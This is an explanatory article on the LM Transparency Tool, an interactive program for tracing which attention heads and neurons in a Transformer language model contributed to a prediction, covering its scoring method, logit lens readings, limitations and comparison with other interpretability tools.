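# The LM Transparency Tool for analysing Transformer language models

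## What is the LM Transparency Tool, and who is it for?

The LM Transparency Tool (LM-TT) is an interactive program for examining how a Transformer language model arrives at a particular prediction. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots. The user enters a sentence and picks one of the model's predictions, and the program draws the part of the computation that mattered most for that prediction. The user can then click on the drawing to inspect individual components and see which words each one made more or less likely.

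Igor Tufanov, Karen Hambardzumyan, Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita released the tool in 2024. It belongs to interpretability research, in which researchers try to explain what neural networks do from their internal workings. This is difficult because a language model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of unlabelled numbers that training adjusts automatically, rather than from rules written by hand.

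### How a Transformer makes a prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

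The revisions are all additions. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update and adds it to the vector that is already there. If *x* is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, then

*x′* = *x* + attention update

*x″* = *x′* + feed-forward update

and *x″* goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since no block overwrites it, the vector at the top of the stack equals the original token's vector plus every update along the way. LM-TT depends on this property, because anyone who has a sum and all of its terms can ask how much each term accounts for.

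Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. Each attention block consists of several parallel heads. At each position, a head gives weights to the current token and every earlier one, then mixes transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights, which add up to 1. For instance, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head might bring information from "keys" to the position where the model predicts "is" or "are".

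The feed-forward block (FFN) works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current vector. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream, so a neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) treats the model's computation as a graph. Each node is a token representation, the state of the residual stream at one position after an attention or feed-forward block, so every token has two nodes per layer. The edges are the operations that connect these nodes. An attention edge can run from an earlier token to a later one, while a feed-forward edge only connects nodes at the same token position. A forward pass, which is one complete run of the model over a sentence, uses every edge in the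 graph.

### The problem of where to look

Even a small model has many components. The smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and about 37,000 neurons. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 1,024 heads and about 350,000 neurons. A ten-token sentence gives that model more than 56,000 attention connections, counting each head's link between each pair of tokens separately, which is too many for a person to go through one at a time to explain a single word.

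Most of a model's components are probably not worth examining on any given input. Tufanov and colleagues point out that many of the components researchers have identified are active only on certain inputs and "dormant" otherwise. Induction heads, a well-known example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so they do little in a text without repetition. Some other heads follow syntactic relations between words, and researchers have linked certain "knowledge neurons" to particular facts. An analyst who opens an induction head on a sentence without repetition will still see a pattern of attention weights, but it will reveal little about what the head does.

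An analyst needs to know which components mattered for a prediction before trying to work out what any of them does. LM-TT first selects those components using information flow routes, a method Ferrando and Voita published earlier in 2024. The method gives each connection an importance score between 0 and 1 and drops every connection that scores below a threshold. The user then explores the remaining graph, which is usually much smaller.

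This convenience is risky because the user will probably never open a component that the method wrongly drops. The rest of the analysis therefore depends on the selection being accurate.

### Release and licence

Three of the four authors listed FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as their affiliation, and Hambardzumyan was also at University College London. Ferrando, of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, did the work during an internship at Meta. The preprint came out in April 2024, and the paper appeared that August in the system demonstrations track of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. Papers in this track present working software, and the ten-page LM-TT paper mostly describes the program and does not formally evaluate it.

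Meta put the code on GitHub and a demo on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and host small applications. The repository is named the LLM Transparency Tool, but the program is the same.

Tufanov and colleagues describe the tool as open-source. According to the README of Meta's *LLM Transparency Tool*, the code is under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people copy and modify it if they credit its makers and do not use it commercially. The most widely used definition of open source, from the Open Source Initiative, does not allow a licence to exclude business use, so "source-available" would be more accurate. The difference will hardly matter to an academic group, but a company would need separate permission from Meta to build the tool into a product.

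### Intended users and uses

The LM Transparency Tool is intended for interpretability researchers and for practitioners who use language models in applications. The stated motive is that people are adopting these models in high-stakes settings, where safety and reliability depend on understanding how the models work internally. The licence will restrict some practitioners' use of the tool. Both groups also need a copy of the model's weights, because the tool reads intermediate values as the model runs. People outside a company therefore cannot use it on a model that the company offers only through a website or a programming interface.

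What the tool should do for these people, according to Tufanov and colleagues, is help them form or check hypotheses about a model more quickly. They suggest four uses, with about a line on each:

- finding components that amplify biases
- checking whether a model takes different internal routes to desired and undesired behaviour, for example in safety work
- checking whether a model solves mathematical tasks by computing the answer or by recalling it
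- inspecting what happens when a model states facts or hallucinates, meaning that it produces plausible falsehoods

Someone interested in gender bias could enter a sentence about a nurse, select the position where the model is about to produce a pronoun, and look for heads or neurons that make "she" more likely and "he" less likely. Someone studying safety could compare the graph for a request the model refuses with the graph for a similar request it answers.

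The paper proposes these uses but does not test any of them, or measure whether people reach correct hypotheses faster with the tool than without it. The closest it comes to a test is two screenshots from OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. In one, the model has to complete the year in which a war that began in 1732 ended, and the feed-forward block at layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. This is relevant to whether the model computes the answer or recalls it, but does not settle the question. A block that compares numbers would produce this result, but so might one that had learned which years tend to follow which in written history. Telling these apart would take many more dates, including unusual ones. In the other screenshot, neurons at layer 5 suppress the token the model has just read, which resembles an earlier finding by Voita and other colleagues.

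### Running the tool

LM-TT is a web application, so a user can install it on a powerful machine and open it from a browser elsewhere. Its interface uses Streamlit, a Python library for building web interfaces to data programs. Streamlit could not draw a graph of a Transformer, so the developers wrote their own component to do this. Hugging Face's *transformers* library handles the model and splits the text into tokens. Another library, TransformerLens, supplies the hooks, which are points in a model's code where outside software can read intermediate values.

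When the user submits a sentence, the tool carries out one forward pass and keeps the following:

- the residual stream before and after every block
- the update that each block added
- the attention weights, each head's output, and the share of that output that came from each token
- the activation of every neuron

The tool uses these values to calculate the importance scores and extract the graph. A single pass covers the predictions at every position in the sentence, so the user can switch between them without running the model again. The tool calculates some finer details, such as the importance of individual heads and neurons within a layer, only when the user clicks on something.

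A new installation supports GPT-2, Llama 2 and OPT, Meta's 2022 model family. All three were already somewhat old when the tool came out, and they are far behind today's models. To add another model that TransformerLens already supports, the user adds its name to a configuration file. For a retrained version of a supported model, the user also gives the location of the new weights. For any other model, the user has to write a new version of TransparentLlm, the Python class that connects the tool to a model, and, according to Meta's instructions, change the Streamlit application too.

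That last route is harder than it sounds. In *llmtt-experiments*, the GitHub user harshitgupta27 describes trying to add LayerSkip models, which are Llama variants trained to be able to stop at an early layer. Writing the new class was not enough, because the tool's server code kept calling the class for TransformerLens models. The user got around this with a "hacky approach", as the README puts it, and then tried to separate the two pieces of code properly. It was easier to get the tool working on Apple computers and to add newer models such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, both of which the user also did.

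Model size is another limit. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters. At the 16-bit precision the tool supports, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up about 60 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary graphics card but feasible on a well-equipped server. The researchers kept to a single machine for simplicity and ease of debugging, and warn that models that need several machines might not work. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, is well outside the tested range. Small models need much less memory, and the tool can run on an ordinary processor if there is no graphics card.

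The interface suits short texts. The paper's sample configuration limits input to 100 characters, although anyone running their own copy can raise the limit. Researchers who want to study hundreds of sentences can call the tool from Python instead. Loading a model, running a sentence through it and getting the graph at a chosen threshold takes only a few lines of code, which are easy to repeat in a loop.

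### Upkeep

Meta no longer seems to maintain the tool. The history of Meta's *llm-transparency-tool-demo* (2024) begins on 14 February 2024, two months before the preprint. The demo's file list shows only six commits (recorded sets of changes), all from one contributor whose username matches Hambardzumyan's address at Meta. The latest commits date from around 15 October 2024, when Meta last updated the demo's build instructions.

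The demo has since stopped working. Meta's page for it now shows the status "Build error", while older copies of the page showed "Running". One possible cause is that the tool's list of required packages leaves nearly all version numbers open. Each new build installs the current releases of those packages, and an incompatible change in any of them can break it. People who install the tool on their own machines could have the same problem and may need to find older versions that work together.

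The project also appears inactive on GitHub. SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, lists the last commit as one year old, rates the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive", and counts no new issues or proposed changes over the previous 30 days. The project has attracted interest, with more than 1,200 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), but for now anyone using LM-TT should expect to fix problems themselves.

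## How does the tool decide which parts of the model mattered?

LM-TT finds the important parts of a model by working backwards from the prediction. At each step it keeps only the connections that account for a large enough share of the vector they feed into. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) divides this method into a search through the graph and a score used to choose which connections to keep.

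### The search

The search begins at the last vector the model computed for the chosen position. It then repeats three steps:

1. List every edge that enters the current node from below.
2. Keep each edge whose importance is above the threshold, τ.
3. Move to the nodes at the lower ends of those edges and start again.

The search stops at the token vectors at the bottom of the model. The edges it kept and the nodes they connect are the information flow routes.

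Suppose that the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, is about to continue "The keys to the cabinet", and that each word is one token. The starting node is the vector for "cabinet" at the top of layer 12. Two edges enter it, one for the feed-forward update and one for the vector that was already there. Both come from the same node, the vector for "cabinet" just after layer 12's attention block. Five attention edges enter that node, one from each word. If "cabinet" scores 0.80, "keys" 0.12 and the other three words 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, a threshold of 0.04 keeps only the edges from "cabinet" and "keys". The search then continues from the layer 11 vectors for those two words.

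The other three words drop out at this layer, along with anything that reached the prediction only through them. These words can still enter the graph at a lower layer, for example if "keys" drew heavily on "The" in layer 3.

The method does not fix the value of the threshold τ. Ferrando and Voita use 0.04 to draw graphs of single predictions in GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama 2. A lower threshold gives a denser graph.

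### Scoring one term of a sum

Every node is a sum of vectors, and each edge supplies one or more of the terms, so the score has to measure how much a single term contributes to the sum. The tool's measure comes from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà developed for BERT and similar models in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). Ferrando and Voita chose ALTI because it is simple and had already helped detect hallucinations in machine translation.

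If a node *y* is the sum of the terms *z₁* + … + *zₘ*, then

proximity(*zⱼ*, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*zⱼ* − *y*‖₁, 0)

importance(*zⱼ*, *y*) = proximity(*zⱼ*, *y*) ÷ the total proximity of all the terms

Here ‖*y*‖₁ is the Manhattan length of *y*, the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. For instance, (4, −2) has a length of 6. Similarly, ‖*zⱼ* − *y*‖₁ is the length of what remains after removing *zⱼ* from the sum *y*. Each term's score is how much shorter *y* becomes without it, or zero if *y* would become longer. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores gives shares that add up to 1.

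Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the score works. Let *z₁* = (3, 1), *z₂* = (1, 2) and *z₃* = (0, −1). Their sum is *y* = (4, 2), with a length of 6.

| Term | Sum without it | Length of that sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z₁* = (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| *z₂* = (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| *z₃* = (0, −1) | (4, 3) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

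The third term, *z₃*, scores zero because it opposes the sum. It still changes the result, since the sum would be (4, 3) without it. The other two scores would be the same without *z₃*, so the importances don't reflect its effect. A component that partly cancels what others have written can therefore be missing from the graph, even when the model depends heavily on that cancellation.

A large term can also score zero if it overshoots the sum. If one term is (10, 0) and the others bring the sum down to (1, 0), removing the large term leaves a vector of length 9, which is longer than the sum.

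An earlier method by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues measured only the Euclidean length of each term, which would give *z₃* about 16% of the total in the example. Ferrando and colleagues used a different method for two reasons. First, token vectors inside a Transformer tend to point in much the same direction, while the terms that enter a sum point in more varied directions, particularly in early layers. A term's direction is therefore informative, but length doesn't measure it. Second, a few positions in these vectors hold disproportionately large numbers. Euclidean length squares every number, so those positions would dominate the score. Manhattan length does not square them, which reduces the problem.

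### Splitting an attention update

The formula needs separate terms, but an attention block adds what looks like a single update. Ferrando and Voita split that update by head and by source token. The output of one head at the current position is

*α₁f*(*x₁*) + *α₂f*(*x₂*) + … + *αₙf*(*xₙ*)

Here *xⱼ* is the vector for token *j*, *αⱼ* is the attention weight the head gives to that token, and *f* is the transformation the head applies. Each product *αⱼf*(*xⱼ*) is what the head copied from token *j*.

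Two parts of this calculation are not linear, which would normally prevent such a split. The attention weights depend on the vectors themselves, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters the block, divides the vector by the standard deviation of its own numbers. Ferrando and Voita treat the weights and standard deviations from this particular forward pass as constants. The transformation *f* then amounts to multiplying by fixed matrices, and the update splits into one vector per head and source token, plus some constant bias terms.

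The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, so with five words to draw on, the attention block at "cabinet" produces 60 such vectors. The residual connection, which carries the old vector for "cabinet" forward unchanged, supplies a 61st. The formula gives an importance to each of the 61 vectors.

The tool then adds up the scores of all 12 heads that link the same pair of nodes to get the importance of the edge between them. Unlike the edge from "keys", the edge from "cabinet" to its own next state also includes the score of the residual connection, so it will often be the strongest edge by a wide margin.

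The tool scores each head before adding the scores, so heads that cancel each other out can still produce an edge. Suppose the residual connection carries (4, 2), while one head copies (2, 0) from "keys" and another copies (−2, 0). The two heads have no combined effect, but the residual connection has a proximity of 6, the first head 2 and the second head 0, so the edge from "keys" gets an importance of 0.25.

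In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita also removed each head-and-token vector that scored below τ before adding up the rest, and rescaled the remaining scores. They noticed no significant difference in the results. In principle, this early removal could matter when many heads each contribute a little from the same token. Twelve heads scoring 0.01 each would give an edge of 0.12, above a threshold of 0.04, but early removal would delete all twelve.

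Treating attention weights as constants also leaves out why a head attended to a particular token. A head sets its weights by comparing a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each token it can attend to. The score counts the information that the head copied from the word "keys", but not whatever led the head to attend to that word rather than to "cabinet". Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, therefore describe information flow routes as decomposing "only the value pathway", meaning the copied content. Their own method also traces credit back through the queries and keys. The simplification is common, however. *DePass* (2025), another attribution method, holds both attention scores and feed-forward activations fixed.

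### Feed-forward blocks and neurons

The feed-forward step is simpler because only two edges enter the new node, one for the residual connection and one for the feed-forward update. Their importance scores normally add up to 1. Both edges lead down to the same node, so the scores rarely affect where the search goes next. They mainly determine whether the feed-forward block appears in the graph.

Ferrando and Voita report that feed-forward updates generally score higher than attention heads. They expected this because each head is only a small part of its attention block, while the feed-forward block is scored as a whole. A single threshold is therefore stricter for heads than for feed-forward blocks. They suggest using a separate threshold for each, but did not try this.

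Their method treats the block as a whole, whereas LM-TT also ranks its individual neurons. Tufanov and colleagues do not give a formula for ranking neurons, but the same one would work. The block's update is a sum of vectors, one for each neuron, so each could replace *zⱼ* in the formula, with the residual connection as one more term.

Several earlier tools ranked neurons by activation, which can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. A neuron with a very high activation scores low if its output vector is short, and zero if that vector points away from the sum.

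### Consequences of scoring this way

A single forward pass produces every value in the formula, so the tool does not need to alter the input, run the model again or calculate gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each internal value. This makes the method fast enough for an interactive tool. It also works on any sentence a user types in, with no other preparation.

However, each score applies to a single step. An importance of 0.12 for "keys" means that "keys" accounts for 12% of one vector in layer 12, not 12% of the prediction. The original ALTI method also calculates an overall share for each input token by multiplying the scores along each path through the layers and adding the results. Ferrando and Voita left out that stage and kept only the scores between directly connected nodes.

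This can make a route look more important than it is. Four edges in a row that each score 0.05 will all pass a threshold of 0.04, although multiplying them gives less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. It can also hide an important contribution. Suppose "cabinet" takes 3% of its vector from "keys" in each of 12 layers and the other 97% from itself, while "keys" draws only on itself. By ALTI's multiplication, "keys" would account for about 31% of the final vector. But the search would drop the connection at every layer, so "keys" would not appear in the graph.

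Another limitation is that the search explains the final vector, not why one word scored higher than another. The formula doesn't use the model's vocabulary, so if GPT-2 gives "are" a slightly higher score than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the graph for that position is the same whichever of the two words the user wants to explain. A head that raises the score of "are" relative to "is" might contribute only a small part of the vector and fall below the threshold, while components that do routine work on every sentence may score highly. Chen and colleagues also found in practice that the scores for an input token did not change when they asked about a different output name.

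The scores also have no sign, so they don't distinguish components that promote a word from components that suppress it. Suppressing a word is different from opposing the sum. A head may write a vector that makes "is" less likely, and if that vector is still present in the sum, the head gets a positive score, just like a head that makes "are" more likely. The user has to look at a component's effect on the vocabulary to tell whether it promotes or suppresses a word.

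To find the components specific to one task, Ferrando and Voita ran their method on two sets of sentences and compared how often each attention head appeared in the graphs. The comparison removes heads that are active in both sets. But someone has to write the second set, and their choice of sentences will affect which heads remain.

### The alternative: activation patching

Ferrando and Voita present their method as an alternative to activation patching, the usual way to find which parts of a model matter for a task. Patching means replacing an internal value with the one the same component produces on a different input, then measuring how the output changes.

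A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A suitable contrast sentence uses three different names, for instance by having Anna give the drink. The researcher runs the model on the contrast sentence and saves the output of one attention head. The next step is to run the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's normal one. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output on the original sentence, such as its score for "Mary", then

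effect of the head = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the head's output from the contrast sentence)

A large effect suggests that the head carries information that depends on the repetition of "John". Repeating the test for other components and connections reveals a circuit, the subset of the model that performs the task.

Ferrando and Voita first object that someone has to design original sentences and matching contrast sentences by hand for every task, and can then study only predictions that fit the design. The results also depend on which contrast the researcher chose. This seriously restricts a tool like LM-TT, where people want to enter any sentence that interests them. A contrast is still useful for a narrow question, because it defines what the researcher is trying to explain. Information flow routes also need a contrast when the question is about a specific task.

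Ferrando and Voita also object that patching requires a lot of computation. Each patch needs another forward pass, and explaining one prediction can take many patches. Patching every attention connection separately would take tens of thousands of passes, even for a ten-token sentence in Llama 2. Their paper acknowledges that researchers were already developing approximations that need less computation, so this objection applies mainly to exact patching.

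Their remaining objection is that patching can trigger self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change to an earlier one. Suppose one head normally supplies "Mary", but another takes over when a researcher patches the first. The output barely changes, so the first head looks unimportant even though it supplied "Mary" on the original run. Information flow routes avoid this problem because finding them does not require changing anything inside the model.

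In that case, the two methods measure different things. The first head contributed to the prediction, but the model could have made the same prediction without it. An importance score reflects only the contribution. Chen and colleagues point out that, in their own similar method, a large contribution need not mean that a component is causally necessary. Finding out what would happen if the head were disabled still requires intervening on the model.

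## What does a user see, and how does that differ from other tools?

LM-TT displays the route to a prediction as a graph. The sentence's tokens are along the bottom, the model's layers are stacked above them, and lines show the connections that scored above the threshold. Users can click on the graph to see everything else, down to single attention heads and neurons.

### A session with the tool

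The user starts in the sidebar by choosing a model, a graphics card or ordinary processor to run it on, and an example sentence, or adding a new one. After the model has run, a row of triangles appears along the top of the graph, one for each token. Clicking a triangle selects the model's prediction at that position. With "The keys to the cabinet", the last triangle shows the route to GPT-2's prediction for the next word, while the one above "keys" shows the route to its prediction for the third word.

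In the graph, green lines are attention edges, purple squares are feed-forward blocks, and circles are residual stream states. Users can adjust the importance threshold in the "Graph" menu. Trying several values makes sense, since a connection that disappears after a tiny change is a poor basis for a conclusion.

Suppose the user clicks the green line from "keys" to "cabinet" in one of the layers. The tool picks out the attention head most responsible for that connection and shows how important the other heads were at the same step. Selecting a head opens an attention map and a contribution map. The attention map holds the weights that the head gave to each token, which always add up to 1. The contribution map holds the importance of what the head copied from each token, and these values add up to the importance of the head itself. Here are some invented values for one head at "cabinet":

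| Token | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| keys | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| to | 0.05 | 0 |
| the | 0.04 | 0 |
| cabinet | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.13 |

This head puts most of its attention weight on "The", but nearly all of its contribution comes from "keys". Even a large weight adds little if the copied vector is very short or points away from the sum. This is common because many heads put most of their weight on the first token when there is nothing useful to copy. Tufanov and colleagues kept the attention map because it can still give an idea of what a head does, such as following a syntactic relation.

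Clicking a purple square lists the neurons that contributed most to that feed-forward update, which are not always the most active ones. A neuron with an activation of 8 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 4, while one with an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 9. The second neuron will normally contribute more, provided its vector points in roughly the same direction as the whole update.

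Clicking a circle brings up "Top tokens", a list of the words that the residual stream at that point comes closest to predicting. The tool also lists the words that the last block promoted and those it suppressed, and can show the same two lists for a single head or neuron.

### Reading vectors as words

All of these word lists come from the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model scores the words in its vocabulary by multiplying its final vector by an output matrix, *W*. The logit lens multiplies an earlier vector by the same matrix:

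scores at layer *ℓ* = *W hℓ*

Here *hℓ* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, so reading up a column of circles can show how a prediction develops. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) traced a 24-layer GPT-2 model on "This book is for" in this way. Up to layer 11, the top words mostly concerned purposes, such as "sale" and "example". The list then shifted towards people, and after layer 20 it began with "anyone", "beginners" and "adults".

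The same multiplication works on an update, because the residual stream is a sum. If a head adds the vector *v*, then *Wv* gives the amount by which it raises or lowers each word's score. The words with the highest values are listed as promoted and those with the lowest as suppressed. For example, a head that adds 2 to the score of "are" and subtracts 1 from the score of "is" raises "are" relative to "is" by 3. Only the differences between words matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. These lists show whether an update raises or lowers a word's score, which the importance scores do not show.

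The amounts are approximate because most models normalise the final vector before scoring it, which rescales each update by a factor that depends on all the others. A setting under "Graph" controls whether LM-TT applies the final normalisation before producing the lists.

The lists also show only an update's direct effect on the output. A head that marks "keys" as plural for a later layer to use could be essential and still produce a list of unrelated words.

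### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers. The model's output depends on the current vector plus every later update, and the lens treats those updates as zero. If the later layers usually add something substantial, the vector without it may not resemble what the output matrix normally receives. Layers can also represent the same information in different ways. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls the failure in early layers "well established".

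The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but struggles on several other models, including OPT-125m, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In more than half of OPT-125m's layers, the top word was often just the input token. They also found that the lens systematically favours some words over others. This bias was around 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by less than 0.01 bits.

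Some models have an additional problem. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score words at the end, whereas Llama models use two different matrices. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, note that early layers in such models tend to be much more readable through the input matrix. Their own tool blends the two by default. At layer *l* of *L*, it uses

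(1 − *l*/*L*) × input matrix + (*l*/*L*) × output matrix

LM-TT projects vectors onto the output vocabulary at every layer, so a meaningless list of tokens from an early layer of Llama 2 isn't evidence that the vector contains nothing useful.

LM-TT lacks two lenses that improve on the logit lens but require preparation for each model. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a change at a given layer affects the model's current and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. It recovers meaningful words from earlier layers than the logit lens does, although its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Neuronpedia,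 a website for exploring the insides of language models, provides ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal" because it does not test whether the model uses the words it finds, even when those words are clear. This weakness affects only the word lists, not the graph.

### The published examples

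Tufanov and colleagues demonstrate the interface on three cases, two of them in OPT-125m. In the example about a war that began in 1732, the feed-forward block that promotes numbers above 32 is at layer 10 of a 12-layer model, where the logit lens is more reliable. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had used activation patching to study how GPT-2 makes the same kind of comparison. LM-TT found a candidate block from a single sentence, with no contrast sentence, but did not test the effect of removing the block.

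Belrose and colleagues' results add plausibility to the other OPT-125m case, in which layer-5 neurons suppress the token just read. If the input token is still the top reading in many of this model's layers, something has to lower its rank before the model can predict a different word. But the same results are a reason to be careful with other word lists from OPT-125m's middle layers.

The last case uses DistilGPT2, a smaller model that learned to imitate GPT-2. As the user clicks from one triangle to the next, the routes are wide for some predictions and narrow for others. Tufanov and colleagues do not explain the difference. A narrow route may reflect a simple computation that uses only a few words, but the threshold can produce the same picture. If twenty earlier tokens each supply 3% of a vector, they account for 60% of it together, yet a threshold of 0.04 removes them all. The user can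 check for this by lowering the threshold before concluding that the model ignored most of the sentence.

### Tools that show part of the process

Most of the older tools that Tufanov and colleagues compare with LM-TT deal with one stage of a prediction. Inseq and Captum are code libraries that score how much each part of the input mattered. Inseq is for text models, while Captum also handles other data, such as images. LIT, a visual tool from Google, combines these scores with counterfactual examples, in which the user changes the input to see how the output changes. All three could help show that "keys" mattered for "are", but not which layers and heads carried the information.

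Ecco goes further inside the model by finding patterns in neuron activations and applying the logit lens to each layer, but it does not pick out the part of the computation that was relevant to a prediction. TransformerLens is the code library that LM-TT uses to read a model's internal values. Researchers can also use it to change those values, which makes it more flexible than LM-TT, but they have to write the experiment in Python.

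LM-Debugger concentrates on feed-forward blocks. At each layer it shows the top words before and after the feed-forward update, along with the ten dominant neurons, ranked by activation. It leaves out attention, so it cannot show how information moved from "keys" to "cabinet". Unlike LM-TT, it has a search function. A user can type "software" and find neurons anywhere in the model that promote related words, without first choosing a sentence in which they are active.

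### Changing the model as well as reading it

The largest gap in LM-TT is that users cannot intervene in the model. The interface may suggest that an attention head matters, but users cannot switch the head off to check.

LM-Debugger had such a control in 2022. Its user can turn a neuron off by setting its activation to zero, or on by setting it to the activation of the most dominant neuron in that layer. Geva and colleagues tried this on the prompt "My wife is working as a", for which GPT-2 predicted "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". They searched for neurons related to software and turned on two, and the top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". This shows that the neurons can change the model's predictions, but not that they normally contribute much to predicting jobs.

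InTraVisTo allows a different kind of edit. The user picks an internal vector, at any layer and position, and replaces one word's component in it with another's:

new *h* = *h* + (*h* · *e*old)(*e*new − *e*old)

Here *h* is the internal vector, *e*old and *e*new are the vectors for the old and new words, and *h* · *e*old measures how strongly the old word is present. Brunello and colleagues used this on Mistral 7B, which had reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. The feed-forward output four layers from the top contained the missing 8, but the model still wrote 3. Injecting an 8 corrected that digit, but the model added an extra 3 at the end.

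Brunello and colleagues believe that InTraVisTo is "the only tool" that can modify hidden states through a graphical interface. They do not discuss LM-Debugger, which is a counterexample if "modify" includes indirect changes. Changing a neuron's activation in LM-Debugger changes what the feed-forward block adds, and therefore the hidden state after it. The claim is more defensible if it covers only directly replacing a word's component in a chosen vector, which LM-Debugger cannot do.

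InTraVisTo also has a flow diagram that resembles LM-TT's graph. It starts with the whole prediction at the top and divides it layer by layer among the components below, so the width of each band represents a share of the final result. LM-TT's scores, by contrast, apply only to single steps. However, InTraVisTo by default calculates these shares from attention weights and the Euclidean lengths of vectors, which ignore direction. It also averages the attention heads in each layer, so the user cannot see which head was responsible.

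*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a newer browser tool, shows the logit lens readings for two prompts as grids, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Users perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. In one example, moving a vector from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". PatchLens runs models on remote servers, including a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, far larger than any model that LM-TT's developers tested. But users have to decide where to patch, because PatchLens does not calculate which components were important.

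There seems to be demand for this. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a logit lens workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students. Several said, without being asked, that they wanted a way to test whether the model used what the lens revealed.

### Units finer than neurons

LM-TT's smallest unit is the neuron, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. One explanation is that models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across several neurons. In that case, even a perfect list of the most important neurons could be hard to interpret.

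In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore draw their graphs with learned features instead. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what the feed-forward blocks do while using only a few of its units at a time. These units are the features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The resulting attribution graph shows how the features affected one another and the output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making such graphs. People can also use it through Neuronpedia without writing code, and users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by June 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

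One of Hanna and colleagues' attribution graphs shows how Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 processes a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet". It includes a feature that seems to respond at the end of plural subjects, which is easier to interpret than a list of neurons. An attribution graph can also explain a particular output word or the difference between two words, such as "are" and "is", whereas LM-TT's graph is the same for both.

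Users can test these explanations too. Gemma 2 correctly completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph contains features for Texas. Hanna and colleagues reversed and amplified those features, then took California features from a similar prompt and raised them to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, although the changes were much larger than anything in a normal run.

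| Tool | Smallest unit | Traces routes from input to output | Editing in the interface | Extra training for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-TT | Attention head or neuron | Yes | None | No |
| LM-Debugger | Neuron | No | Neurons | No |
| InTraVisTo | Whole block | Yes | Internal vectors | No |
| PatchLens | Vector at one layer and position | No | Internal vectors | No |
| circuit-tracer on Neuronpedia | Learned feature | Yes | Features | Yes |

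The main drawback of learned features is that someone has to train transcoders for each model. Hanna and colleagues list ready-made sets for only a few models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Transcoders also only approximate the feed-forward blocks they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced these blocks in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the predicted next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. For a graph of a single prompt, they add the difference back as "error nodes", which makes the output match exactly but leaves part of the computation unexplained. LM-TT works with the model's own components, so it avoids both the training and the approximation errors.

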